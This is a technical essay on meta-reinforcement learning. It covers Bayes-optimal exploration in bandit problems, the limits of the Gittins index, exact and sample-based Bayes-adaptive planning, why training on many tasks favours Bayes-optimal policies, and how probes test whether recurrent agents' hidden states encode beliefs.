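Asking first lowers the expected reward on the first pull by 0.85 but raises it by far more afterwards. Even with only two pulls, asking first would be best, with an expected total of 5.55 compared with 3.2 for guessing twice. With a single pull, the agent should guess.

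Thompson sampling never pulls the informative arm. It samples a target from its belief and pulls the arm that would be best if that sample were correct. That arm is always the sampled target, which would give a reward of 5, because the informative arm isn't the best under any of the ten hypotheses. The expected total for Thompson sampling is 11.0, even with the correct prior and perfect belief updates. The flaw is that it chooses each action as if the sampled target were certainly correct, so it gives no weight to information about which arm is the target.

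Wang and colleagues' agent learned the optimal strategy, which was to pull the informative arm once and then the target for the rest of the trial. They made the problem easier by giving the previous reward in *one-hot* form, with a separate input for each possible value, so the network didn't have to distinguish 0.2 from 0.3 on a single scale. Thompson sampling searched for the target by guessing, and UCB did worse because it tried every arm once even after finding the target.

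The result shows that ordinary reward training can produce a policy that gives up reward for information. It is weaker evidence of how the network represents uncertainty. Since the informative arm never moves, the network can always pull it first and then choose the arm that corresponds to the reward, with no uncertainty left to track after the first pull.

### What the Gittins index guarantees

With several unknown arms, the agent has to consider every combination of results on all of them. The Gittins index avoids this by rating each arm on its own:

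G = max_τ E[ ∑_{t<τ} γᵗ rₜ ] / E[ ∑_{t<τ} γᵗ ].

Here τ is a rule for when to stop pulling the arm after at least one pull, such as "stop after the first loss". The index is the highest ratio of discounted reward to discounted time any such rule can achieve. It also equals the rate L of a known arm that would leave the agent indifferent between the two arms. Without discounting and with a limit on the number of pulls, the formula gives the thresholds above. With a limit of two pulls, stopping after a loss yields an expected reward of 5/6 over an expected 3/2 pulls, a ratio of 5/9.

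Gittins's optimality proof applies to independent arms in an endless trial with geometric discounting. It works because pulling one arm only delays the rewards from the others by one step, which multiplies them all by the same γ. In a trial with a fixed end, each pull also leaves less time to learn about the other arms, so their indices change without their being pulled.

The index can then pick the wrong arm. Suppose two pulls are left, one arm is untried and the other has given five wins and four losses, both starting from a uniform prior. The untried arm has an index of 5/9, or about 0.556. The tested arm has an expected payout of 6/11 and an index of 19/34, or about 0.559, so the index strategy pulls it. But a loss would only lower its expected payout to 1/2, the same as the untried arm's. No result would give the agent a reason to switch, and the two pulls are worth 12/11, or 1.091.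 Starting with the untried arm is worth

1/2 + 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · 6/11 ≈ 1.106.

The index overstates the tested arm's value because it is calculated using a fallback with a known reward rate of about 0.559, which would be worth switching to after a loss. The real fallback gives a reward only half the time.

Papers on meta-reinforcement learning disagree about when the Gittins strategy is Bayes-optimal. Duan and colleagues describe it as Bayes-optimal for discounted, infinite trials, which is correct, though their own trials had a fixed end. Wang and colleagues call it Bayes-optimal "in the finite-horizon case". Lattimore shows that this is false in general, using a two-pull counterexample with normally distributed rewards. He traces the claim of finite-horizon optimality to a 2012 paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, who gave no proof. Wang and colleagues ran their bandit simulations partly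 with software from that paper.

The error probably matters little for their two-armed bandits. In Lattimore's experiments, the Gittins strategy and the Bayes-optimal one were almost indistinguishable for two arms and short trials, provided the index accounted for the number of pulls left. Jacko warns that versions with a discount factor or a shortened horizon tend to explore too little and may not beat a greedy strategy.

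Where RL² scored higher than Gittins on bandit problems, either the difference was due to chance or the Gittins reference was below the optimum. Matching the Gittins score therefore doesn't establish that a policy is Bayes-optimal.

### Small bandits have exact solutions

For two arms that pay 0 or 1, an experimenter doesn't need a stand-in for the optimum. With independent uniform priors, the four win and loss counts determine the belief, and in a trial of fixed length their sum also gives the number of pulls left. For a trial of n pulls, the number of possible sets of counts, including the final ones, is

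(n + 4)(n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1) / 24.

A 20-pull trial has 10,626 possible sets of counts, but about 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) possible 20-pull histories. Backward induction needs to visit each set of counts only once, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

Jacko calls it a myth that this problem is intractable. His program found the best first pull for a 120-pull trial in about 0.06 seconds. With 32 gigabytes of memory, it could handle trials of up to 4,440 pulls, though those of around 4,000 took a few days. Wang and colleagues tested their agents on 100-pull bandits with independent arms, which have about 4.6 million sets of counts, so an exact comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy was feasible.

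Exact solutions also show how much worse the usual strategies perform. In Jacko's calculations, UCB with its standard settings had five to ten times the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy. Jacko also cites a proof by Berry that the optimal two-armed policy always stays with an arm after a win, though it doesn't always switch after a loss, as the example in the first section showed.

### Planning when the problem is too large

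The number of possible combinations of counts grows quickly with the number of arms. Five arms and 100 pulls give about 47 trillion. The random MDPs of Duan and colleagues, with 10 states and 5 actions, require 500 counts just to record how often each action led from each state to each possible next state. The rewards in these MDPs were also noisy real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs to work through.

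Looking ahead from the current belief, instead of solving for every belief, helps only a little. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the size of a full search grows as the number of states raised to the power of the search depth, so looking 10 steps ahead with 10 states means about 10 billion possibilities. *Learning is planning* (2012) concludes that no efficient method can compute exact Bayes-optimal behaviour for MDPs and priors in general, and that even staying within a fixed margin of the optimum at every step is intractable. It is often feasible, however, to stay within that margin at all but a limited number of steps, where the limit grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

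Approximate planners examine a sample of the possible futures. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) introduced an influential example, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP). BAMCP builds a tree of possible histories starting from the present. For each simulation, it draws one task from the current belief, plays through that task, and uses the rewards to update the estimated values along its path. It doesn't recompute the belief during the simulation, which saves most of the computation. As the number of simulations grows, its choices converge to those of the Bayes-optimal policy.

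Both BAMCP and Thompson sampling draw single tasks from the belief. Thompson sampling acts on one draw, while BAMCP averages over many. BAMCP's simulated choices depend only on what the agent would have seen by that point. In the eleven-armed problem, the branch "asked and received 0.2" occurs only in simulations where the second arm is the target. Pulling the second arm in that branch always gives a reward of 5, so BAMCP assigns a high value to asking.

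*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends this method to goals that specify what must happen over time, such as visiting one place before another. It saves computation by ending a simulation as soon as the goal becomes impossible.

Other planners use neural networks to choose which futures to examine. In *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), each node in the search tree holds a vector that represents a belief. One network suggests actions from this vector, and another estimates how much reward will follow. The vector can distinguish beliefs that have the same simple statistics for each unknown quantity. This matters when the unknowns depend on each other, as the two payout rates do when they sum to one.

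De Vries designed a method called VariBASeD to shift computation from training to planning. It combines a learned belief with a planner that simulates many futures in parallel and concentrates on the promising ones. The preprint *VariBASed* (2026) reports that this improved performance in small experiments, but the results in de Vries's dissertation are more mixed. More planning clearly helped in a small grid world where the agent had to find a goal, but made performance slightly worse when the agent had to find the highest point of an unknown function. The baseline RL² agent did not learn in this set-up, perhaps because it was poorly tuned, so the experiments do not show whether this kind of planning does better than a well-trained recurrent network.

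## Why would training on many tasks produce Bayes-optimal behaviour?

RL² does none of the planning described in the last section. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) explains why training on reward should still push a network towards the Bayes-optimal policy. It starts with prediction, where the mathematics is simplest, then moves on to action.

### Learning to predict

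The single arm from the first section pays with probability 0.25 or 0.75. A network can be trained to predict the result of each pull, as a probability, from the results before it. For each training sequence, the program draws a task w from the task distribution P(w), then draws a sequence of results x from that task. The network never sees w. Its loss on the sequence is −log π(x), where π(x) is the product of the probabilities it gave to the results in x.

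The expected loss is

∑_w P(w) ∑_x P(x | w) · [−log π(x)].

The term in brackets depends on the sequence but not on the task. Summing over tasks first therefore gives

−∑_x P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = ∑_w P(w) · P(x | w).

This is the *cross-entropy* between P and π, and it is smallest when π equals P. So the best predictor is P itself, known as the *Bayesian mixture*: the average of the tasks' own distributions, weighted by the prior. Its prediction for step t, given the earlier results x_{<t}, is

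P(x_t | x_{<t}) = ∑_w P(w | x_{<t}) · P(x_t | w, x_{<t}).

The optimal prediction is the *posterior predictive*, which averages the tasks' predictions, weighting each task by its probability under the current belief. It therefore depends on the belief, even though the belief was never a training target.

Suppose training samples 1,600 arms, of which about 800 are good and 800 are bad. About 600 of the good arms and 200 of the bad ones pay on the first pull. Of these 800 arms, about 450 good ones and 50 bad ones pay again, which is 500 out of 800, or 0.625, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave in the first section. The network only has to fit the average result of the next pull after a win, because the sampling has already mixed the tasks in the right proportions.

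Binz and colleagues give a shorter argument for this conclusion. They use Aitchison's 1975 theorem that the posterior predictive distribution maximises expected log-likelihood, averaged over the task distribution.

The Bayesian predictor also learns quickly. Over a whole sequence, its loss is at most log(1/P(w)) higher than that of a predictor that knew the task, where P(w) is the prior probability of the true task. With two equally likely arms, this bound is log 2, or about 0.69, however long the sequence. The Bayesian predictions converge to those of the true task, but the predictor may never become certain which task it is in, because two tasks that imply identical predictions keep their prior odds.

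### From prediction to action

RL² trains a policy to maximise the return averaged over the task distribution, an objective with the same form as the expected loss. The policy that maximises this average without access to w is Bayes-optimal by definition. RL² estimates the average from a sample of trials, so it is a *Monte Carlo* method.

The belief enters through the same kind of counting. Consider all the sampled trials in which the agent reached history h and then took action a. Their average return from that point is

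Q(h, a) = ∑_w P(w | h) · Q(w, h, a),

where Q(w, h, a) is the expected return if the task is w. An algorithm that records how well an action turned out after a given history is therefore averaging over tasks with the posterior as weights, without computing the posterior.

Learning to act is harder than learning to predict, though, because the agent is never shown the right action and its own policy determines which histories it sees. Ortega and colleagues therefore combine learning from samples with gradual improvement of the policy. In their template, the network estimates the value of each action. The agent chooses at random at first and increasingly favours actions with higher estimates as training proceeds, so the network can learn about many possible continuations before the agent commits to one. Ortega and colleagues note that policy gradients, which RL² uses, would also work.

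### Imitating experts who know the task

If a designer knows the best policy for each task, it may seem easier to train the network to copy it. The agent acts, and at each step the loss compares its action probabilities with those of an expert who knows w. By the same argument as for prediction, the best imitator is

π(a | h) = ∑_w P(w | h) · P_expert(a | w, h).

Sampling from this mixture means drawing a task from the belief and acting as the expert for that task would, which is Thompson sampling. A perfect imitator therefore never pulls the informative arm in the eleven-armed problem from the last section, since no expert has a reason to. This flaw doesn't arise in the experiment where Duan and colleagues trained a network to copy the Gittins strategy, because that strategy chooses arms using only the history.

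Imitation also shows why an agent must not treat its own past actions as evidence about the task. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always holds the prize. If the model then picks box 1 at random, it treats the choice as if the expert had made it and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, when the correct probability is still one half.

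The two ways of updating the belief, after action a and outcome o, are

P(w | a, o) ∝ P(w) · P(a | w) · P(o | w, a), if the expert chose a;

P(w | do(a), o) ∝ P(w) · P(o | w, a), if the agent chose a.

The notation do(a) marks the action as an *intervention*, here a choice made without knowledge of w. The second line matches the formula in the first section, where the agent's policy cancelled out.

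The same paper shows how severe this mistake can be in a five-armed bandit, where the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent that mistakes its own pull for the expert's multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is best, relative to any other arm, by 6. If the arm then gives no reward, the agent divides those odds by only 3, so it still ends up more confident in that arm than before the pull. In three runs of 20 pulls, an agent that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm twice. An agent that treated its past actions as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

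RL² avoids the problem because the agent chooses its own actions during training without knowing the task, so the actions in its training data are never evidence about w by themselves. The problem returns when a designer has only recordings of experts. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, the recording can't show what would have happened next. *Shaking the foundations* left the general case as an open problem.

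### What has to be true for the argument to work

The derivation locates the optimum, but a trained network reaches it only under certain conditions.

One condition is that the network must be able to express the optimal policy. A network without memory can't express it even in the two-pull bandit from the first section, however long it trains. Binz and colleagues don't consider this a serious obstacle in general, since wide enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

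Training must also find the right weights. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees it will, and rely on experiments in which trained networks came close to exact Bayesian inference. Duan and colleagues traced the shortfall they found on 50-armed bandits to the outer loop, which had failed to find the right weights.

The memory has to be large enough to hold a sufficient statistic, and the size needed depends on the tasks. In the worst case, no two histories can share a memory state, so the number of states needed grows exponentially with the length of the trial.

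The hidden state needs the same starting value in every trial. If it started at one value for good arms and another for bad ones, the network could predict the payout correctly from the first pull, and training would not teach it to learn from results. If the hidden state later started from a neutral value, the network could not infer which kind of arm it faced.

The argument covers only histories that occur in training. A sequence with probability zero adds nothing to the expected loss, whatever the model outputs after it, and a rare sequence adds very little. An agent's policy also affects which histories occur. With two independent arms, for example, the optimal policy always stays with an arm after a win. An agent that follows this policy never wins on the left and then moves to the right, so its return doesn't depend on what it would do after that. Ortega and colleagues also warn about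 sequences longer than those in training. A later section covers tasks that differ from the training tasks.

### A state machine for coin tosses

Ortega and colleagues describe a trained recurrent network as a *state machine*, with a set of states, a rule for moving between them after each observation, and an output for each state. They worked out the smallest state machine for predicting flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

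As with the unknown arm in the last section, the prediction depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, so the smallest machine has one state for each pair of counts. Heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same state, where the prediction is 1/2. After 20 tosses there are 1,048,576 possible histories but only 21 possible numbers of heads. From the start through the twentieth toss, 231 states cover about 2.1 million histories.

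The task distribution determines how many histories can share a state. If the coin's bias could only be 0.25 or 0.75, the agent would need to track only the difference between the number of heads and tails, so 41 states would cover the same 20 tosses.

Ortega and colleagues then trained a network of 20 LSTM units on 100,000 sequences of 10 tosses from the original coin, which could have any bias. They plotted the network's memory states along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed a lattice much like that of the smallest machine, although nobody had programmed the network to count. The plot leaves out the other directions, where the network may have kept some record of the order of the tosses.

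The objective doesn't discourage a network from storing more than it needs. A network that stored every toss in order, and counted the heads only when it made a prediction, would have the same loss as one that stored only the numbers of heads and tails. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it rises if the memory lacks information needed for prediction, but storing extra information doesn't change it. Training therefore favours sufficient statistics, but not minimal ones. Ortega and colleagues report that trained networks often aren't minimal in practice, and that different random starting weights can produce different machines. Merging equivalent histories may still make learning easier, because the network has fewer separate cases to learn.

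### Does optimal behaviour require a belief?

An optimal agent may need to remember even less than an optimal predictor. The agent has to distinguish two histories only if they require different behaviour, now or later in the trial.

In the last section's three-pull problem, one arm is known to pay with probability 0.55 and the other is unknown. The optimal policy is to pull the unknown arm until it loses, then use the known arm for the rest of the trial. An immediate loss lowers the unknown arm's expected payout to 1/3, while a win followed by a loss leaves it at 1/2. Both are below 0.55, so the agent should switch to the known arm in either case. It can therefore act optimally by remembering only whether the unknown arm has lost, even though the posterior can't be recovered from that one bit.

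Near-optimal behaviour requires even less. An agent that always pulled the known arm would need no memory and still earn 96% of the optimal return.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) characterises when the states compatible with a single history have no optimal action in common, and quantifies the loss from not knowing the state. If the states do share an optimal action, the agent can choose it without knowing which state it is in.

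A more varied problem can force the agent to remember more. Suppose it pulls the unknown arm twice and only then learns the known arm's rate, which could be anything between 0 and 1. With one pull left, it should choose the unknown arm after a win and a loss if the known rate is below 1/2, but after two losses only if the known rate is below 1/4. To choose correctly for every rate, the agent has to remember the unknown arm's expected payout, which is the mean of its belief, but it doesn't need the whole distribution.

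### Proofs about what an agent must represent

*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) defines an *information state* as a function of the history that is sufficient to compute the expected reward and predict its own next value. An agent can plan with such a summary by dynamic programming. If the summary meets the definition only approximately, the paper shows a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of optimal.

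They do not show that an optimal agent must have an information state, and the three-pull example is a counterexample to that claim. The agent's single bit is enough for an optimal policy, but it is not an information state because it doesn't determine the expected reward of pulling the unknown arm again, which may be 1/3 or 1/2 after a loss.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, worked in the other direction, from performance to representation. They proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which predicts the effects of interventions as well as correlations. More precisely, the model can be reconstructed from the agent's policies under those changes. The assumptions are demanding. The agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, and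 it has to do well under every mixture of local changes to the environment's variables, without retraining or exploring after a change. An RL² agent, by contrast, makes a series of decisions and usually has to explore before it can do well on a new task.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. The environment is finite and fully observed, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal can consist of up to n subgoals in sequence. If the agent's chance of success on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its policy determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

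√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent and a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, such as seeing a transition at most k times in a set number of attempts or seeing it more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals indicates how likely the transition is. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next step don't need such a model. They caution that the theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

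A hidden task makes the environment partially observed, so this theorem doesn't cover RL² either. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to partially observed environments and to agents that choose partly at random. However, the goals in that proof refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

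*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the result closest to the question of beliefs. The agent bets on whether a specified event will follow a specified sequence of actions. If its memory is the same after two histories that call for opposite bets, it must bet badly after at least one of them. With the good-or-bad arm, the next pull has a 0.625 chance of paying after win-win-loss and a 0.375 chance after win-loss-loss. If the two histories are equally common, an agent that can't tell them apart wins half its bets, 20% fewer than an optimal agent. Nayebi turns this reasoning into a general lower bound on regret. The bound applies to average performance, so we can use it to infer something about an agent's memory even if the agent isn't perfect.

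An agent can tell two histories apart without holding a probability for each. It should make the same bet whether an event's chance is 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that even perfect betting doesn't, in general, reveal the underlying probabilities. They can be recovered if the agent also chooses between the event and lotteries with many different odds, much as the varying known rate forced the agent to remember an expected payout. An ordinary bandit agent doesn't get this range of choices. Its training rewards it only for the pulls it makes, so the theorem constrains its memory only where those pulls depend on telling histories apart.

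Nayebi also shows that if two agents' regret approaches zero on the same bets, and neither agent keeps distinctions that the confident bets don't require, then their memories must be equivalent up to a relabelling of the states. Reward training doesn't ensure the second condition, since an agent can bet perfectly on coin tosses and still remember their order.

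## Can an agent's belief be read from its hidden state?

An RL² agent can earn much the same reward with very different memory contents, so researchers examine its activations directly, often with a probe.

### How a probe works

An experimenter freezes the weights of an agent trained to play bandits, runs the agent on a few thousand new trials, and saves its hidden state and the history so far after every pull. Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior for each history. The experimenter trains a probe on some of the trials to predict this posterior from the hidden state, then measures the probe's error on the rest.

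A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of the activations, sometimes followed by a fixed curve that turns the sum into a probability. A *nonlinear probe* is usually a small neural network. The hand-made network in the first section stores the log-odds that the arm is good, so a linear probe with a logistic curve reads its belief exactly. But a linear probe can miss information that the hidden state contains. Suppose a hidden state stores p₁ and p₂, the probabilities that the left and right arms are good. These determine the probability that both arms are of the same kind, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A linear probe could fail to find this probability because it is not a weighted sum of p₁ and p₂.

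The experimenter also has to decide what the probe should predict. One option is the true task. An agent facing the arm that pays with probability 0.25 or 0.75 might remember only whether it has had more wins or more losses. After three pulls, a probe of this memory can identify the type of arm correctly 84% of the time, which is as accurate as the best prediction from the full record of results. But the probability that the arm is the 0.75 type is 0.96 after three wins and only 0.75 after two wins and a loss, and the agent's memory is the same in both cases. Accuracy doesn't reveal this loss of information, but the log loss from the last section does. It averages 0.38 for the true posterior and 0.43 for the best probe of the agent's memory.

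A probe for the arm's expected payout can miss uncertainty too. If the rate could be anything between 0 and 1, the expected payout is 1/2 after one win and one loss, and also after ten of each, although the agent should be much less sure of the rate in the first case. A test for uncertainty needs a target that reflects the spread of the posterior. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, uses entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely.

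### Reading a belief from an untrained network

A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing. Suppose a network has one hidden number h, which starts at 0 and follows the fixed rule h ← (h + r)/2, where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After three pulls of a single arm, each possible history gives a different value of h.

| Results, in order | h | Probability that the arm is good |
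|---|---|---|
| loss, loss, loss | 0 | 0.04 |
| win, loss, loss | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| loss, win, loss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| win, win, loss | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| loss, loss, win | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| win, loss, win | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| loss, win, win | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| win, win, win | 0.875 | 0.96 |

A flexible enough probe can learn this table and recover the posterior perfectly. But the rule for h would be the same if the two possible payout rates were 0.1 and 0.9, so the information about the task distribution comes entirely from the probe.

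A linear probe makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the table, the probability rises with h except in the two middle rows. The best straight line through these points, with each history weighted by how often it occurs, explains 84% of the variance in the posterior. A probe result is therefore hard to interpret until the experimenter has run the same probe on an untrained network.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained RL² agents with 256 recurrent units on two-armed bandits with 40 pulls. They used a neural network with three hidden layers as a probe to recover the number of pulls and wins on each arm from the agents' recurrent layers. The probe's error was low even when the recurrent layers were untrained. They concluded that decoding alone can't establish that two systems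 represent the same thing, and turned to state-machine simulation, which the next section describes.

Testing on new histories also helps, because a probe that has memorised a table can't look up a history it has never seen. Short trials often repeat the same histories, so new trials may not provide new ones. Three pulls of one arm can produce only eight histories, so the test trials repeat those used to fit the probe, while 20 pulls can produce more than a million. Hidden states from the same trial also resemble each other, so the experimenter should keep each trial entirely in either the fitting set or the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for the reasoning chains of language models. A probe of an untrained network can still partly pass such a test, since similar histories often produce similar hidden states and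 similar posteriors.

### Networks trained to predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, used most of these controls. Their networks took no actions and only predicted future reward, in simulations of experiments in which mice smell an odour and receive a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always came in one version of the task and was omitted 10% of the time in the other, where a longer wait made an omission more likely. If no reward has come by the time half of the rewards would have arrived, the probability of an omission is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18, and it reaches 1 once the longest possible delay has passed.

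The researchers trained 12 networks of 50 GRUs on each version. The training signal at each step was a single number, the error in the predicted reward, while the correct belief was a distribution over 25 states, each defined by the phase of the experiment and the time spent in it. They fitted a linear probe on one session of 1,000 odour presentations and tested it on another.

| Version | Variance in belief explained, untrained | Variance in belief explained, trained |
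|---|---|---|
| Reward always comes | 38% | 61% |
| Reward omitted 10% of the time | 41% | 67% |

Training made the belief easier to read, even though the belief was not part of the training signal. But the untrained networks already reached about three fifths of the trained networks' 67%, so that figure alone greatly overstates the effect of training.

Networks with only two units predicted reward about as accurately as a model that used the exact belief, but a linear probe recovered much less of the belief from them than from larger networks. In these experiments, the expected future reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, so a network can predict it without storing every probability. The larger networks stored more of the belief than they needed to predict reward.

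Hennig and colleagues then made the untrained baseline stronger. They scaled a network's random recurrent weights so that its activity faded slowly, left those weights fixed, and trained only the final weighted sum that predicts reward. In this approach, called *reservoir computing*, the random network produces varied signals that a simple readout can combine into many different quantities. The best of these networks predicted reward nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and linear probes could recover the belief from them too.

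The trained networks did differ from the random ones in how their activity changed over time. In the version with omissions, the correct belief returns to its resting state about 15 steps after an odour if no reward comes. The trained networks' activity mostly followed this pattern, whereas the best random networks took around 200 steps to settle. The correct belief also takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. Every trained network with 50 units showed this difference, but on average the best random networks did not. This comparison doesn't use a fitted probe, so computation done by the probe can't explain the result.

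In another simulation, rewards were small or large for blocks of five presentations, and the network received no label for the block type. This type is similar to a hidden task, and trained networks had distinct activity for the two types. But a single reward identifies the block, so there is little uncertainty to represent. None of the networks in these simulations chose actions, so they did not have to explore.

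### Information about the belief during training

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied agents that act. They trained recurrent networks by Q-learning, in which the network estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. During training they repeatedly measured the *mutual information* between the hidden state and the correct belief, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the two are unrelated and, unlike a linear probe, it also captures nonlinear relationships. They estimated it with another neural network, which gives a lower bound.

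One of the test environments was a T-shaped maze. A signal at the start shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember it along a corridor of 50 or 100 steps. Five types of recurrent network were each trained four times. In the shorter maze, the return and the mutual information both rose during training, with a correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return. LSTMs had difficulty learning the maze and also had much lower mutual information than the other networks.

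This is weaker evidence about hidden tasks than it appears. The shorter maze has 102 non-final states, 51 positions in each of two layouts, so a network that perfectly encodes the current state carries log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits of information about it. The best networks reached about 6.5. But position alone accounts for 5.67 of those bits and the layout for only one, so a network could pass the 5-bit mark without encoding where the treasure was. The belief in this maze is also always certain, since the agent sees the signal and its moves never fail, so the score measures memory rather than how the network represents uncertainty.

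The agent's movement also affects the mutual information. Lambrechts and colleagues measured it on histories from each agent's current policy. An agent that never gets beyond the first ten positions meets at most 20 states, which limits its mutual information to 4.3 bits however good its memory is. Some of the rise during training could therefore come from agents travelling further. To check this, the researchers measured the same networks on histories from more random policies. The mutual information was lower when the policy was noisier, but it still rose during training, even when every action was random. A fully random policy doesn't change during training, so the rise in that case must come from the network.

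In their mountain environment, the agent tries to reach a summit but observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. In the harder version, it starts out facing north, south, east or west without being told which, and its actions are relative to that direction. The direction stays fixed, so it acts as a hidden task the agent must infer from changes in altitude. Return rose sharply as the mutual information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits, with an overall correlation of 0.60. Since both quantities increase with training, the correlation doesn't show that better beliefs caused better returns.

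The most informative test added randomly drifting variables that had no effect on reward and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, information about these variables in the hidden state fell, while information about the relevant variables rose. The fall would not be expected if the network were simply recording everything. Both trends continued in the maze long after the policy had become optimal. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the network still held more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them. Still, a random reservoir would not be selective for the variables that matter for reward, so this selectivity must come from training.

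### Comparing RL² with an agent that knows the task

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested RL² without a probe, by comparing its behavior with that of another agent. They erased the other agent's memory after every episode but told it which task it faced from the second episode onwards. They reasoned that if the two agents behaved alike, RL² must be carrying a belief about the task from one episode to the next.

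The bandit had two possible tasks. In one, the left arm always paid 1 and the right arm never paid, and in the other the arms were reversed. Each trial had ten pulls, and each pull counted as an episode. Both agents chose the first arm at random and then chose the paying arm every time, for an average reward of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 per trial. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both agents also searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second, and they took 15.5 steps on average to reach it.

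This result shows that the agent carries over the information it needs about the task. Alver and Precup also interpreted it as confirmation that the activations of RL² act as belief states, but in the bandit, one pull removes all uncertainty. The probability the agent should assign to the first task is 0.5 before that pull and either 0 or 1 afterwards, so an agent that stores a label, "left" or "right", behaves exactly like one that maintains a probability.

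Noisier arms would separate these possibilities. Suppose the better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Over ten pulls, an agent that is told which arm is better after its first pull earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25 on average. An agent that has to infer this can earn at most about 6.65, which requires combining evidence from many pulls. An agent that remembers only its last pull, staying after a win and switching after a loss, earns 6.125. An RL² agent that scored close to 6.65 would have to store something more graded than a label, though it might be a count rather than a probability.

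### Single units and the prefrontal cortex

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) proposed that the prefrontal cortex learns through changes in its activity, much as an RL² network does, while dopamine trains its connections more slowly. To test this, they trained LSTM agents on tasks that neuroscientists had given to animals and people, and examined what individual units responded to.

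One task was a bandit whose payout rates were stable in some periods and changed often in others. In the trained network, 37% of the units tracked how volatile the rates were. The same group's 2016 work had found behavioural evidence of sensitivity to volatility, since the fitted learning rate was higher on volatile bandits. This result adds evidence of a volatility signal inside the network.

In another task, only one of two targets, left or right, gave a reward, and the rewarded target switched from time to time. The network's activity at the start of each choice formed two clusters, one for each rewarded target, and jumped between them after a switch. A single unexpected outcome is enough to reveal a switch, so these clusters could again be labels rather than degrees of belief.

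Wang and colleagues compared their network with the brains of monkeys on a task whose payout rates changed from time to time. Neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex carry information about the last choice, the last reward, the combination of the two and the current value of the options. The network had units that encoded each of these. An agent could use them to build a belief, but an agent that only kept a running average of reward would need them too. The resemblance therefore supports the idea that both systems learn from recent results, but doesn't settle whether either one represents uncertainty.

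### Does the belief drive the agent's choices?

A probe may find information in the activations that the agent doesn't use. A likely example comes from Kuo and colleagues, who gave RL² a version of the eleven-armed problem in which one arm's reward reveals the target, but supplied that reward as an ordinary number instead of in one-hot form. The agent learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't consistently use the information it gave.

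The same kind of flexible probe could nevertheless recover the correct belief about the target from the recurrent layer, with a mean squared error of about 0.005. The error was about 0.065 in the small layer that the activations pass through before the network chooses an action. Information about the correct belief therefore seems to have been in the agent's memory but partly lost before it could affect the action. The errors varied widely between training runs. Kuo and colleagues also measured them on histories produced by a Bayes-optimal agent, so they may not apply to RL²'s own trials.

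An agent that explores in order to learn should sometimes pick an arm because it is uncertain about it, so its choices can show whether uncertainty has an effect. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in four-armed bandits whose rewards drifted over time. The study compared 24 recurrent network designs, trained by meta-reinforcement learning, with 31 men who had each played 300 rounds. The best network, an LSTM with noise added to its computations, performed as well as the people. Greater uncertainty about an arm made people more likely to choose it, but did not make the networks more likely to do so.

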